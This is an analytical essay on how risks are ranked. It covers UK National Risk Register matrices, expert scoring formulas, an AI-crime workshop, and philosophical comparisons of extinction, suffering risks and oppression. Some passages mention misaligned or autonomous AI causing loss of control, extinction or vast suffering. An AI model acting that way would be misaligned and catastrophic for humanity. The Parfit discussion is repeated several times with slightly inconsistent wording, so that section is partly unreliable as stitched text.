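Deaths and money are only part of the impact score. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials grade each scenario on seven dimensions, including essential services, security and the environment, and combine the grades. On the scales for deaths and money, each level starts at about five times as many deaths as the one below but ten times the cost, so the implied cost per death rises from about £1 million at the bottom to £10 million at the top.

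#### Adding or multiplying scores

Both scales are logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the quantity instead of adding a fixed amount. This lets officials show a 0.1% risk and a 30% risk on the same page. It also affects how to combine the scores.

Many organisations multiply a likelihood score by an impact score. Krisper objects that multiplication has no meaning on an ordinal scale, where the numbers are only labels. On a logarithmic scale, adding the scores makes more sense, because

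log(probability × harm) = log(probability) + log(harm),

and each score is roughly a logarithm. Take a risk with a 50% chance of 4 deaths, which scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, and another with a 0.5% chance of 100 deaths, which scores 2 and 3. Multiplying gives 5 and 6, so the second risk ranks higher. Adding gives 6 and 5, so the first does. Addition is right here, since the expected deaths are 2 and 0.5.

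A slightly higher total still does not reliably mean more expected deaths. A risk that scores 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact can have from 2 to 50 expected deaths, while one that scores 3 on both can have from 0.4 to 10.

#### Two time horizons on one axis

The likelihood axis covers two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and five years for accidents and natural hazards. The government says it uses different periods because malicious threats change faster. This is sensible for forecasting but distorts comparisons between the two groups. A cyberattack with a 4% chance in two years scores 3. If the danger stays constant, its chance over five years is 1 − 0.96²·⁵, or about 9.7%, which would score 4. Some deliberate attacks therefore appear one band less likely than equally frequent accidents.

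#### A top level with no upper limit

The 2026 matrix puts a pandemic and a failure of the water supply in the same cell, with catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the population, or about 35 million people, falls ill, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). If 1% of them died, there would be 350,000 deaths. A water failure that killed 1,100 people would get the same impact score.

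Because the top severity level has no upper limit, the matrix can rank the worse outcome of an event below a much milder one. The hypothetical grid attack from the first section had a 10% chance of killing 2,000 people and a 1% chance of killing 500,000. Both outcomes are catastrophic on the Register's scale, so the more likely one would rank higher, even though the other accounts for 5,000 of the 5,200 expected deaths.

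The uncertainty about a single risk can span many cells of the matrix. One new entry for 2026 is a mass failure of computer systems like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* (2026) reports that the official estimate runs from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. That range covers nine of the 25 cells, but the matrix shows the risk in only one.

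### How the Register missed a pandemic, and where it puts AI

The 2017 edition estimated that an emerging infectious disease could cause up to 100 deaths, which would be "moderate" on the current scale. Covid-19 then killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Researchers at Cambridge and Oxford later told Parliament that the estimate was far too low even given the evidence available in 2017.

The Register did cover a large pandemic as a separate risk, but used a scenario based on influenza. The government assumed that a plan for influenza would also work for other airborne diseases. Changing the rule for combining likelihood and impact would not have corrected the entry for new diseases, because the mistake was in the scenario, where officials had discounted the kind of outbreak that happened three years later.

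AI could pose a similar problem, because it has no entry of its own in the 2026 matrix. The UK government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The matrix covers only "acute" risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains that estimates of probability and impact work less well for chronic risks, which are systemic and enduring. The government assesses these in a separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, without placing them on the matrix.

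AI affects the matrix indirectly, because officials have to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse. According to the guide, AI can automate cyberattacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Defence Online (2026) reports that the 2026 edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. All three have a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, but a reader can't tell how much of either score is due to AI.

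Keeping AI off the matrix makes sense for slow changes such as the loss of jobs, but it is harder to justify for sudden ones. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis answered that the technology department's own AI risk register includes them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, three months after the new edition appeared, the government began preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments usually handle. This would be an acute risk by the Register's definition. Putting it on the matrix would require a likelihood band, and any band would be easy to dispute,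 but leaving it off means nobody can compare it with a flood or a pandemic.

### How readers understand matrices

Even a well-made risk matrix is of little use if readers assume the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve*, using the Register's likelihood bands in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total.

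In the first experiment, 1,426 people read about two imaginary flood risks. Some saw the risks in a standard matrix, some in one with square cells, and some in one whose cells grew larger towards the most serious corner. The rest read a short paragraph. They all answered eight basic questions, such as which flood would do more harm, and 18 harder ones that required them to understand the uneven steps between bands. For example, they had to decide which of two flood schemes had reduced the likelihood more. Cutting a likelihood from 20% to 4% and cutting it from 0.8% to 0.16% both move a risk down one band, but the first cut is 25 times as large in percentage points.

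Across the two experiments, the matrices were not always better than plain text. The most helpful change was to label the levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Larger cells also seemed to help, though the evidence was weaker. The government had adopted larger cells in the Register by 2023, but the 2026 guide still numbers the levels from 1 to 5.

The participants were members of the public, whereas the Register is mainly for people who plan for emergencies. But expertise may not solve the problem. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which 93% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic scales.

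People also preferred reducing a flood's impact to reducing its likelihood, and no design changed this. On a scale with fivefold steps, moving down one level on either axis cuts expected harm by about the same proportion, but preferring to reduce impact is still reasonable for someone who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes.

### The case for matrices

The best argument for a matrix is that it helps people discuss risks. Sutherland and colleagues note that risk managers often use one to think through what could happen and what they might do about it. If one planner rates a blackout "moderate" and another rates it "catastrophic", they may discover that the first was imagining six hours without power and the second two weeks. Each cell covers a wide range, but that hardly matters for discussion as long as nobody later treats the cells as measurements.

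A matrix also shows likelihood and severity separately, which a single score does not. Someone who cares mostly about the worst outcomes can read along the top row. The UK government rarely needs an exact order because it plans partly for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of electricity.

Cox's results are the strongest objection to risk matrices when an organisation uses the cells to divide up money. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them. Krisper goes further and would replace matrices with calculations that use ranges of probability and loss.

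AI companies often rely on capability thresholds that trigger safeguards instead of using either method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) points out that because nobody measures the risk itself, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. A quantitative model would address this, but for a new kind of attack most of its inputs would be expert guesses, so it might be no more accurate than a matrix. Its advantage is that critics can see each assumption, change it and check whether the ranking changes.

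In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) doubt that policymakers can confidently estimate the likelihood or severity of many new AI risks. They propose putting less effort into prediction and more into reducing society's weak points, limiting how far harm spreads and staying able to adapt. This is good advice when one measure, such as backup power for hospitals, helps against many dangers. But a government that can't afford every such measure will still have to compare them, which requires judging how likely the harms are and how bad they would be.

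### Testing the Delphi study's average score

The Delphi study's average severity score weights levels 1 to 5 by the probabilities experts gave them, so it avoids the matrix's wide likelihood bands. But it treats every step between levels as equal, even though going from severe to catastrophic can mean millions more deaths, while going from negligible to minor can mean no more deaths at all.

Two invented risks show how much this can matter.

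| Level | Risk A | Risk B | Assumed deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| 2 Minor | 10% | 20% | 0 |
| 3 Substantial | 40% | 20% | 10 |
| 4 Severe | 45% | 20% | 10,000 |
| 5 Catastrophic | 5% | 20% | 10 million |

The average scores put A first:

- A: (0.10 × 2) + (0.40 × 3) + (0.45 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 3.45
- B: 0.20 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 3.00

The expected deaths put B first by a factor of four:

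- A: (0.40 × 10) + (0.45 × 10,000) + (0.05 × 10,000,000) = 504,504
- B: 0.20 × (10 + 10,000 + 10,000,000) = 2,002,002

Level 5 accounts for more than 99% of the expected deaths for both risks, so the order depends almost entirely on the chance of a catastrophe, which is 5% for A and 20% for B. The average score gives that difference much less weight. Moving one percentage point of probability from level 4 to level 5 raises the score by 0.01, the same as moving it from level 1 to level 2. But the first change adds 99,900 expected deaths, while the second adds none.

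#### Changing the assumed deaths

The figures of 10,000 and 10 million are examples, because the study's scale fixes only the boundary between levels 4 and 5, at a million deaths, and both levels are very wide. The next table keeps level 3 at 10 deaths and varies the figures for levels 4 and 5.

| Deaths at level 4 | Deaths at level 5 | Expected deaths, A | Expected deaths, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 505,000 | 2,002,000 |
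| 10,000 | 1.1 million | 60,000 | 222,000 |
| 500,000 | 2 million | 325,000 | 500,000 |
| 900,000 | 1.2 million | 465,000 | 420,000 |

A comes first only in the last row. In general, if level 4 means d deaths and level 5 means D deaths, A has more expected deaths when

4 + 0.45d + 0.05D > 2 + 0.20d + 0.20D,

which simplifies to D < 1.67d + 13. A catastrophe would have to be less than about 1.7 times as deadly as a severe event. This is possible on the study's scale only if the typical severe event kills at least 600,000 people. At the other extreme, B can never have more than four times A's expected deaths, however deadly level 5 is, because its chance of reaching that level is only four times as high.

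When harm is measured in money, the average score is wrong for this pair whatever figures anyone picks, because a catastrophe ($100 billion or more) costs at least ten times as much as a severe event (up to $10 billion).

The average score would match expected deaths if the levels were evenly spaced, for example at 0, 250,000, 500,000, 750,000 and 1 million deaths. If each level is ten times as bad as the one before, the score gives the average order of magnitude of the harm, which is a reasonable measure of how bad things will typically get. Risk A is more likely than B to cause serious trouble, but someone who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should put B first.

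Similarly, in the real results, false information ranks above misalignment by average score but below it by chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues publish both figures, so readers can rank the risks by either.

#### A chart that counts the same thing twice

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart on the study's results website, plots the average score on one axis and the probability of substantial or worse harm on the other, and describes the risks in the top right corner as needing immediate attention. The chart does not reliably recover the missing information, because both axes summarise the same five probabilities and risks that score high on one tend to score high on the other. Risk A would be plotted at 3.45 and 90%, and risk B at 3.00 and 60%. A looks more urgent on both axes, even though it has a quarter of B's expected deaths.

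A better comparison gives the probability of reaching each level or worse.

| Outcome | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or worse | 100% | 80% |
| Level 3 or worse | 90% | 60% |
| Level 4 or worse | 50% | 40% |
| Level 5 | 5% | 20% |

Plotted with losses on the horizontal axis, these figures form what engineers call a loss exceedance curve, which Krisper recommends in place of a matrix. If one risk had the higher probability in every row, it would have the higher expected harm under any set of values that rises from level to level, and nobody would need to agree on the values. Here the curves cross between levels 4 and 5, so the order of A and B depends on how much worse a catastrophe is than a severe event.

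### Keeping several criteria separate

People often want to compare risks on more than likelihood and severity. A risk may be worse for ecosystems than for human health, or easy to carry out but also easy to stop. The simplest way to handle more criteria is to make a separate ranked list for each one.

In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency published *Unfinished Business*, a report in which about 75 of its managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems on four criteria: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as damage to buildings and crops. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, tied for first place on cancer but does no real damage to ecosystems. Global warming and the loss of the ozone layer were among the worst problems for ecosystems.

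The agency did not merge the four lists, because that would have required deciding how many cases of cancer are as bad as a ruined wetland. This was honest, but it left the decision to whoever set the budget. The lists were still useful because some problems ranked high on several of them and others ranked fairly low on all of them. The staff found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its own estimates of risk. For example, the agency put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites relative to their estimated risk, and little into indoor air pollution.

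The staff judged each problem with existing controls in place. A low rank could therefore mean that regulation was working, and cutting its budget might move the problem back up the list. Similarly, the risk of an AI model helping with weapons may look small because of the company's safeguards, which a budget cut would remove.

### Merging criteria with a formula

A workshop at University College London in February 2019 used a formula to rank crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. The organisers invited 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government. *AI-enabled future crime* (2020) reports the results.

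Small groups rated each crime on four criteria:

- **Harm** to victims or society.
- **Profit**, meaning how far the crime would achieve the criminal's aim, whether money, terror or something else.
- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime would be.
- **Difficulty of defeat**, or how hard it would be to prevent, detect or make unprofitable.

For each criterion, a group placed crimes written on sticky notes on a grid of 16 squares. The grid's seven columns had heights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the best and worst columns held one crime each and the middle column held four. This method, called Q-sorting, makes people concentrate on the extremes and saves them from arguing over the exact order of similar items. But it records only relative positions, so the most harmful crime gets the same score whether it is slightly worse than the next one or a thousand times worse.

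The organisers gave the columns scores from −3 to +3, merged crimes that were nearly the same, and averaged the groups' results. They then rescaled each criterion so that its average was 0 and its typical spread was 1. The overall score for each crime was

min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit).

The first sum roughly represents likelihood and the second impact. The organisers took the smaller of the two, which favoured crimes that scored high on both. Adding the two would let a very high score on one make up for a low score on the other, as these invented examples show.

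| Crime | Likelihood side | Impact side | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petty online fraud | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Release of a designed virus | −2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Voice fraud ranks last when likelihood and severity scores are added, but first when each risk is ranked by the lower of its two scores. Ranking by the lower score suits police who want a list of crimes that they will probably face and that will matter when they do. It works badly for catastrophic risks, because once likelihood is the lower score, greater harm doesn't raise a risk's rank. The virus therefore comes last however many people it might kill.

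Another problem is that the profit criterion can overlap with harm or likelihood. If a terrorist's aim is to kill people, harm and profit measure the same thing, and the formula counts it twice. If a thief's aim is money, profit is mainly a motive. It makes the crime more likely, so it arguably belongs under likelihood rather than severity.

#### How the top choice has held up

The workshop ranked 18 crimes and put faked audio and video of real people first. The other five in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, personalised phishing messages, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

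The first choice looks good in hindsight. Participants foresaw criminals impersonating relatives to get money from elderly people, using fake voices to get into secure systems, and making fake recordings of politicians. Criminals now clone relatives' voices for fraud, and in January 2024 a fake recording of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters not to vote in a primary. Participants were less worried about profit than about the other three criteria, partly because they expected individuals to be easier targets than institutions. Early in 2024, however, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues.

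These cases show that the workshop identified a real and growing crime, but confirming that it is the worst of the 18 would require comparable figures for all of them. Some of the workshop's other rankings look less accurate so far. Driverless vehicles have not become a common terrorist weapon, while cyberattacks that use machine learning, which the workshop put in the middle group, now concern the British government enough that it includes them in its guide to the Register. The 15-year period runs until 2034, so the order could still change.

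The workshop also ranked crimes against individual victims low. It put AI-assisted stalking in the bottom group because the harm, though severe for the victim, doesn't spread. A charity that supports stalking victims would have good reason to use a different ranking.

### Letting people set the weights

A ranker can ask people how much each criterion matters to them instead of fixing a formula in advance. The usual method is a weighted sum, and small changes in the weights can reverse the order. Suppose a designed virus scores 90 out of 100 for deaths and 10 for loss of liberty, while a surveillance state scores 5 and 85. With equal weights, the virus gets 50 points and the surveillance state gets 45. With 45% of the weight on deaths and 55% on liberty, the virus gets 46 and the surveillance state gets 49. Few people know their own values precisely enough to choose between those two sets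 of weights.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that takes this difficulty into account. Florig, Morgan and colleagues described it in 2001 and tested it with 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. Experts first define the risks and summarize each one on a standard sheet. The sheets cover matters such as expected deaths per year, the most deaths likely in a single event, long-term illness, how well scientists understand the risk, and how much control students and parents have over it. Participants therefore see both the expected harm and a bad case before they rank the risks.

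Each participant then ranks the risks by putting the sheets in order by overall judgement. They also state how much weight each criterion should have, and the researchers use these weights to calculate a second ranking. If the two rankings differ, the participant can reconsider either one. Someone who gives deaths most of the weight but ranks a rare illness above bus crashes may have misread a sheet, or may care about something the weights don't reflect. The participants next discuss the risks as a group and agree on a joint ranking, after which each person can revise their own.

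In a test with 218 risk managers, the two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent, and most participants were satisfied with the results. Different people and groups produced similar orders even when they disagreed about how much each criterion mattered, so a ranking may not require prior agreement on values. But the participants worked from the same sheets, and experts could base many of the figures in them on records of accidents and illness. A sheet for misaligned AI would need a figure for expected deaths per year, and the experts writing it could disagree by a factor of a hundred or more, even before anyone discussed how to weight the criteria.

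## Weighing extinction against smaller catastrophes

Two people can agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about how much worse human extinction would be than a disaster that kills a million people. Their answers depend on whether they count people who have not been born yet and whether they think some lives are worse than no life at all, two questions that evidence about AI can't settle.

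### The break-even probability

Suppose that AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, which would kill 8 billion people, and a 20% chance of causing a disaster that kills 1 million. The expected deaths are:

- Extinction: 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000
- Smaller disaster: 0.20 × 1,000,000 = 200,000

If extinction has a 1% chance of killing 8 billion people and a smaller disaster has a 20% chance of killing 1 million, extinction is 20 times less likely, but its expected death toll is 400 times higher (80 million compared with 200,000). The expected tolls would be equal if the probability of extinction were 200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, which is 0.0025%, or 1 in 40,000. Even if the smaller disaster were certain, this break-even probability would rise only to 1 in 8,000.

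A person can therefore be quite sceptical about extinction and still rank it first. Superforecasters, the less worried group in the 2022 tournament, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, about 150 times the break-even figure. The calculation assumes only that every death counts equally and that expected deaths are the right measure. It does not count people who might live in the future.

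### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. They are right if the difference is measured in deaths, since with today's population the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill another 80 million.

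Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and survivors of the first war could rebuild, while extinction would end human history. If that possible history were compressed into a day, civilisation so far would take up less than a second.

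Parfit expected two very different groups to agree that extinction would be much worse than a smaller catastrophe. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world would regret that the greatest achievements never came. The argument therefore doesn't require utilitarianism.

Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. This ranking depends on the survivors' chance of recovering. If they have a 70% chance of rebuilding, the first war destroys 30% of the expected future and extinction destroys the other 70%. If their chance is below 50%, the difference between peace and the first war is greater. Anyone who accepts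 Parfit's values still has to estimate that chance before ranking a disaster that kills nearly everyone.

### Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, put numbers on the lost future. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there could be

10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ future lives.

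Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives. In the example above, extinction now outweighs the smaller disaster by 500 million to 1 instead of 400 to 1, and the break-even probability falls to 1 in 50 billion.

A bolder estimate in the same paper includes minds that run on computers across the reachable universe, and comes to 10⁵² lives. Bostrom gives this estimate a 1% chance of being right and considers cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values that cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, but multiplying his inputs gives 10³⁰. Correcting the figure multiplies it by ten billion but doesn't change the conclusion, which shows how little the argument depends on exact numbers once the future is this large.

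Bostrom's proposed rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This differs from the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so every option has the same worst case, and Bostrom argues that people who followed the second rule would act as though extinction were near.

The numbers depend on the assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, whether or not the person already exists. People who reject these assumptions may still want to prevent extinction. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a shared project that deserves loyalty. But that loyalty isn't a quantity that can be multiplied by 10¹⁶, so it gives no reason to rank extinction as 500 million times worse than anything else. James Lenman,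 whom Bostrom also cites, thinks it hardly matters when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon.

Counting future lives also changes the value of preventing the smaller disaster. If a disaster that killed a million people raised the chance of extinction by just one in a billion, the 20% risk of it would mean an expected loss of 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁶ = 2 million future lives, ten times the 200,000 expected direct deaths. Nobody has good evidence about whether such a disaster would change the chance of extinction by so small an amount.

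#### Why high risk can weaken the argument

Harris's *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that reducing existential risk is less valuable when the risk is high. For example, if humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last about 5 centuries. If the risk is 0.1%, it can expect to last about 1,000 centuries. Cutting this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points adds about 18 days of expected future in the first case and 10 years in the second. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives requires humanity to last ten million centuries, far longer than in either case.

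One possible reply, found in Bostrom's paper, is that the danger may fall sharply once humanity has settled other planets and few dangerous technologies remain to be discovered. If so, the enormous numbers apply again. But anyone who relies on them has to expect the risk to be low in later centuries, even if they think it is high in this one.

### Counting only people who will exist anyway

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Extinction still kills 8 billion people, 400 times as many as the smaller catastrophe. But the 10¹⁶ future lives don't count, because people who are never born don't lose anything. Parfit's second step, from 99% of people dying to everyone dying, is then smaller than his first, from peace to 99% dying.

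These views have trouble with harms to later generations, a difficulty philosophers call the non-identity problem. A major policy changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. People who suffer from a bad policy in 200 years would probably not have existed under a better one, so if their lives are worth living, the policy is not worse for any of them. Parfit was sure that such a policy could still be wrong but admitted he had found no principle that explained why.

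Person-affecting views can also justify taking large risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligent AI immediately with never launching it, from the perspective of people alive today. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

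(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Someone can rank extinction as the worst harm and still, by the same values, have reason to accept a high risk of it, because all the potential victims will otherwise die within decades. A ranking of harms leaves out what people might gain by taking the risk.

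In Bostrom's more detailed models, which include progress in safety, a short pause before launch is often best. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future people, for later work, but notes that even very long delays can be worthwhile from that perspective if they lower existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

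### Futures worse than extinction

Some writers rank suffering risks, or s-risks, above extinction. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines these as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Someone might cause the suffering deliberately or as a side effect of a large project, or it might result from natural processes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that survival need not lead to utopia, and that humans or misaligned AI could spread suffering by colonising space.

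Extinction and suffering can also occur together. *Risks of astronomical suffering*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. "Extinction" therefore doesn't describe a single level of severity, since what follows it can vary. An AI that merely kept people as pets would cause neither extinction nor immense suffering. Bostrom's 2013 paper allows for a "hellish" column beyond the worst one on its grid but doesn't explore it.

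A small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a good one. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a good future has a value of 1, and humanity, if it survives, has a 99% chance of a good future and a 1% chance of a hellish one. Survival then has a positive expected value only if the hellish future is less than 99 times as bad as the good one is good. Someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad would rank survival below extinction unless the chance of a hellish future fell below about 0.1%.

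In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe why someone might use such lopsided weights. Making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem about ten times worse. They calculate that if goodness has an upper limit near the value of an ordinary utopia and badness has no limit, a chance of about 1 in 10²² of the worst possible future would be enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation. They present this as a problem for the idea that goodness has an upper limit. Parfit likewise held that the badness of suffering has no limit, and concluded that the value of good lives can't have one either.

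None of this shows that survival is bad. Whether it is depends on how likely hellish futures are and on how much happiness could make up for extreme suffering. There is even less evidence about the likelihood of hellish futures than about the likelihood of extinction.

### When tiny probabilities decide the order

One objection to giving vast harms so much weight is that nobody can estimate very small probabilities reliably. If future lives count, extinction with a probability of 1 in 50 billion ranks equal to the smaller disaster. No forecaster could tell that probability from 1 in 5 trillion, which would make extinction's expected harm a hundred times lower. Someone could therefore rank almost any extinction scenario first by giving it a probability that is too small to estimate reliably but large enough to outweigh the smaller disaster.

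Bostrom replies that a risk isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify. A calculation that gives a tiny probability may also contain a mistake. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000 when the analysis is flawed, the overall probability is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. This is a good reason not to dismiss a risk because of one calculation. It helps little with ranking risks, since the chance of a flaw is itself a guess and the case for any safety measure may be flawed too.

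A second objection would apply even if the probabilities were exact. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who could either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minute chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence in the distant future. Choosing by expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and most people find it absurd: for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some large enough prize makes the gamble better.

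Avoiding it is harder than it looks. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade seems good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to do one of three things:

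- accept gambles like the final ticket
- refuse some trades where the prize could grow without limit for a tiny loss of probability
- deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

They show that the same problem arises for years of suffering.

One way to avoid this problem is to cap how good an outcome can be. Wilkinson objects that today's choices would then depend on unrelated events in ancient Egypt, since the amount of good that already exists would affect how much a further benefit counts. Wilkinson defends a version of this argument against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

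Another option is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. For a ranking, this brings back the problem of splitting categories. A 1% risk of extinction divided into 10,000 equally likely scenarios would be ignored, because each scenario's probability would be 1 in a million.

Wilkinson also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust, citing research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), Schwitzgebel instead concludes from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox that formal decision theory is a tool people can put aside when enormous values make it give bad results.

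People can follow that advice and still rank extinction above the smaller disaster, because a 1% chance is not tiny and extinction's 400-to-1 lead doesn't depend on counting future lives. The objections apply more strongly to spending decisions, because one donor or agency may change the probability of extinction by less than a billionth.

### Where permanent oppression fits

Suppose the list also includes a permanent worldwide regime that kills few people but uses AI to watch everyone and crush all opposition. People debated a similar alternative to extinction during the Cold War, under the slogan "better red than dead". McMahan (1986) thought the question too narrow, mainly because it left out the effects of nuclear war on future generations.

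The table ranks the three outcomes by severity, leaving probability aside.

| What counts | Worst | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | Extinction | A million deaths | Oppression |
| Effects on people alive now | Extinction, unless life under the regime is worse than death | Oppression | A million deaths |
| Humanity's whole future, following Bostrom | Extinction and oppression, roughly equal | – | A million deaths |
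| Mainly suffering | Oppression, if it causes vast suffering | Depends on the future that extinction would prevent | Depends on the same thing |

For people alive now, global oppression is much worse than a disaster that kills a million people. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the disaster destroys 40 million years of life, which is less than two days for each of the world's 8 billion people. Most people would give up more than two days of life to avoid spending the rest of it under an oppressive regime.

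Bostrom describes permanent failures short of extinction as "of comparable seriousness" to extinction for humanity's whole future. This may be too coarse. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future permanently 5% less valuable. If an undamaged future is worth 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Under maxipok, humanity should still accept the government, because a 5% loss isn't an existential catastrophe. Accepting would have the higher expected value only if the extinction risk were above 5%.

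The same method can compare extinction with harsher regimes. If extinction has a 1% chance and permanent oppression has a 3% chance, oppression has the greater expected loss when it destroys more than a third of the future's value. A regime under which most lives were worse than no life would destroy more than 100% of that value, so its expected loss would be greater than extinction's even if the two were equally likely.

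These comparisons also depend on how long a "permanent" catastrophe would last. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and chemical control of people's brains might make a regime impossible to overthrow, but also that stagnation is less likely to last through a longer period. A regime with a 0.1% chance of falling each century would last 100,000 years on average, which is 0.01% of the billion years that Parfit and Bostrom have in mind. If humanity then recovered fully, and life under the regime had been no worse than not existing, extinction would destroy at least 10,000 times as much value as the regime did.

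## How popular rankings are built

Popular rankings of AI dangers involve the same four steps as expert studies: choosing the items, grading the outcomes, assigning probabilities and combining the results. Their authors rarely describe these steps and sometimes skip one, so readers often have to work out from the entries what first place means.

### What gets onto the list

*Nightmare on AI Street* includes a light-hearted "Horror Index" that charts 16 scenarios by how terrifying and how likely they are. It comes from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and campaign groups. The written entries start with dancing animal memes and end with Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligent AI punishes everyone who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. The last seven entries mix real harms with fiction.

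| Place | Entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Scam calls with a cloned voice | Happening now |
| 11 | Election interference | Happening now |
| 12 | *The Matrix*, where machines enslave people | Film plot |
| 13 | Automated surveillance | Happening now |
| 14 | Environmental impact of data centres | Happening now, long-term effects unclear |
| 15 | Fake sexual images of real people | Happening now |
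| 16 | Roko's Basilisk | Thought experiment |

A scale of likelihood doesn't suit this mixture of existing and speculative harms. Fake sexual images already exist, so their probability is 100%, and it is more useful to ask how many people they harm. Researchers can count reported cases of some existing harms, but not of speculative ones such as machines farming humans for electricity. Time's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* describes a steady rise in incidents such as deepfake scams and chatbot-induced delusions.

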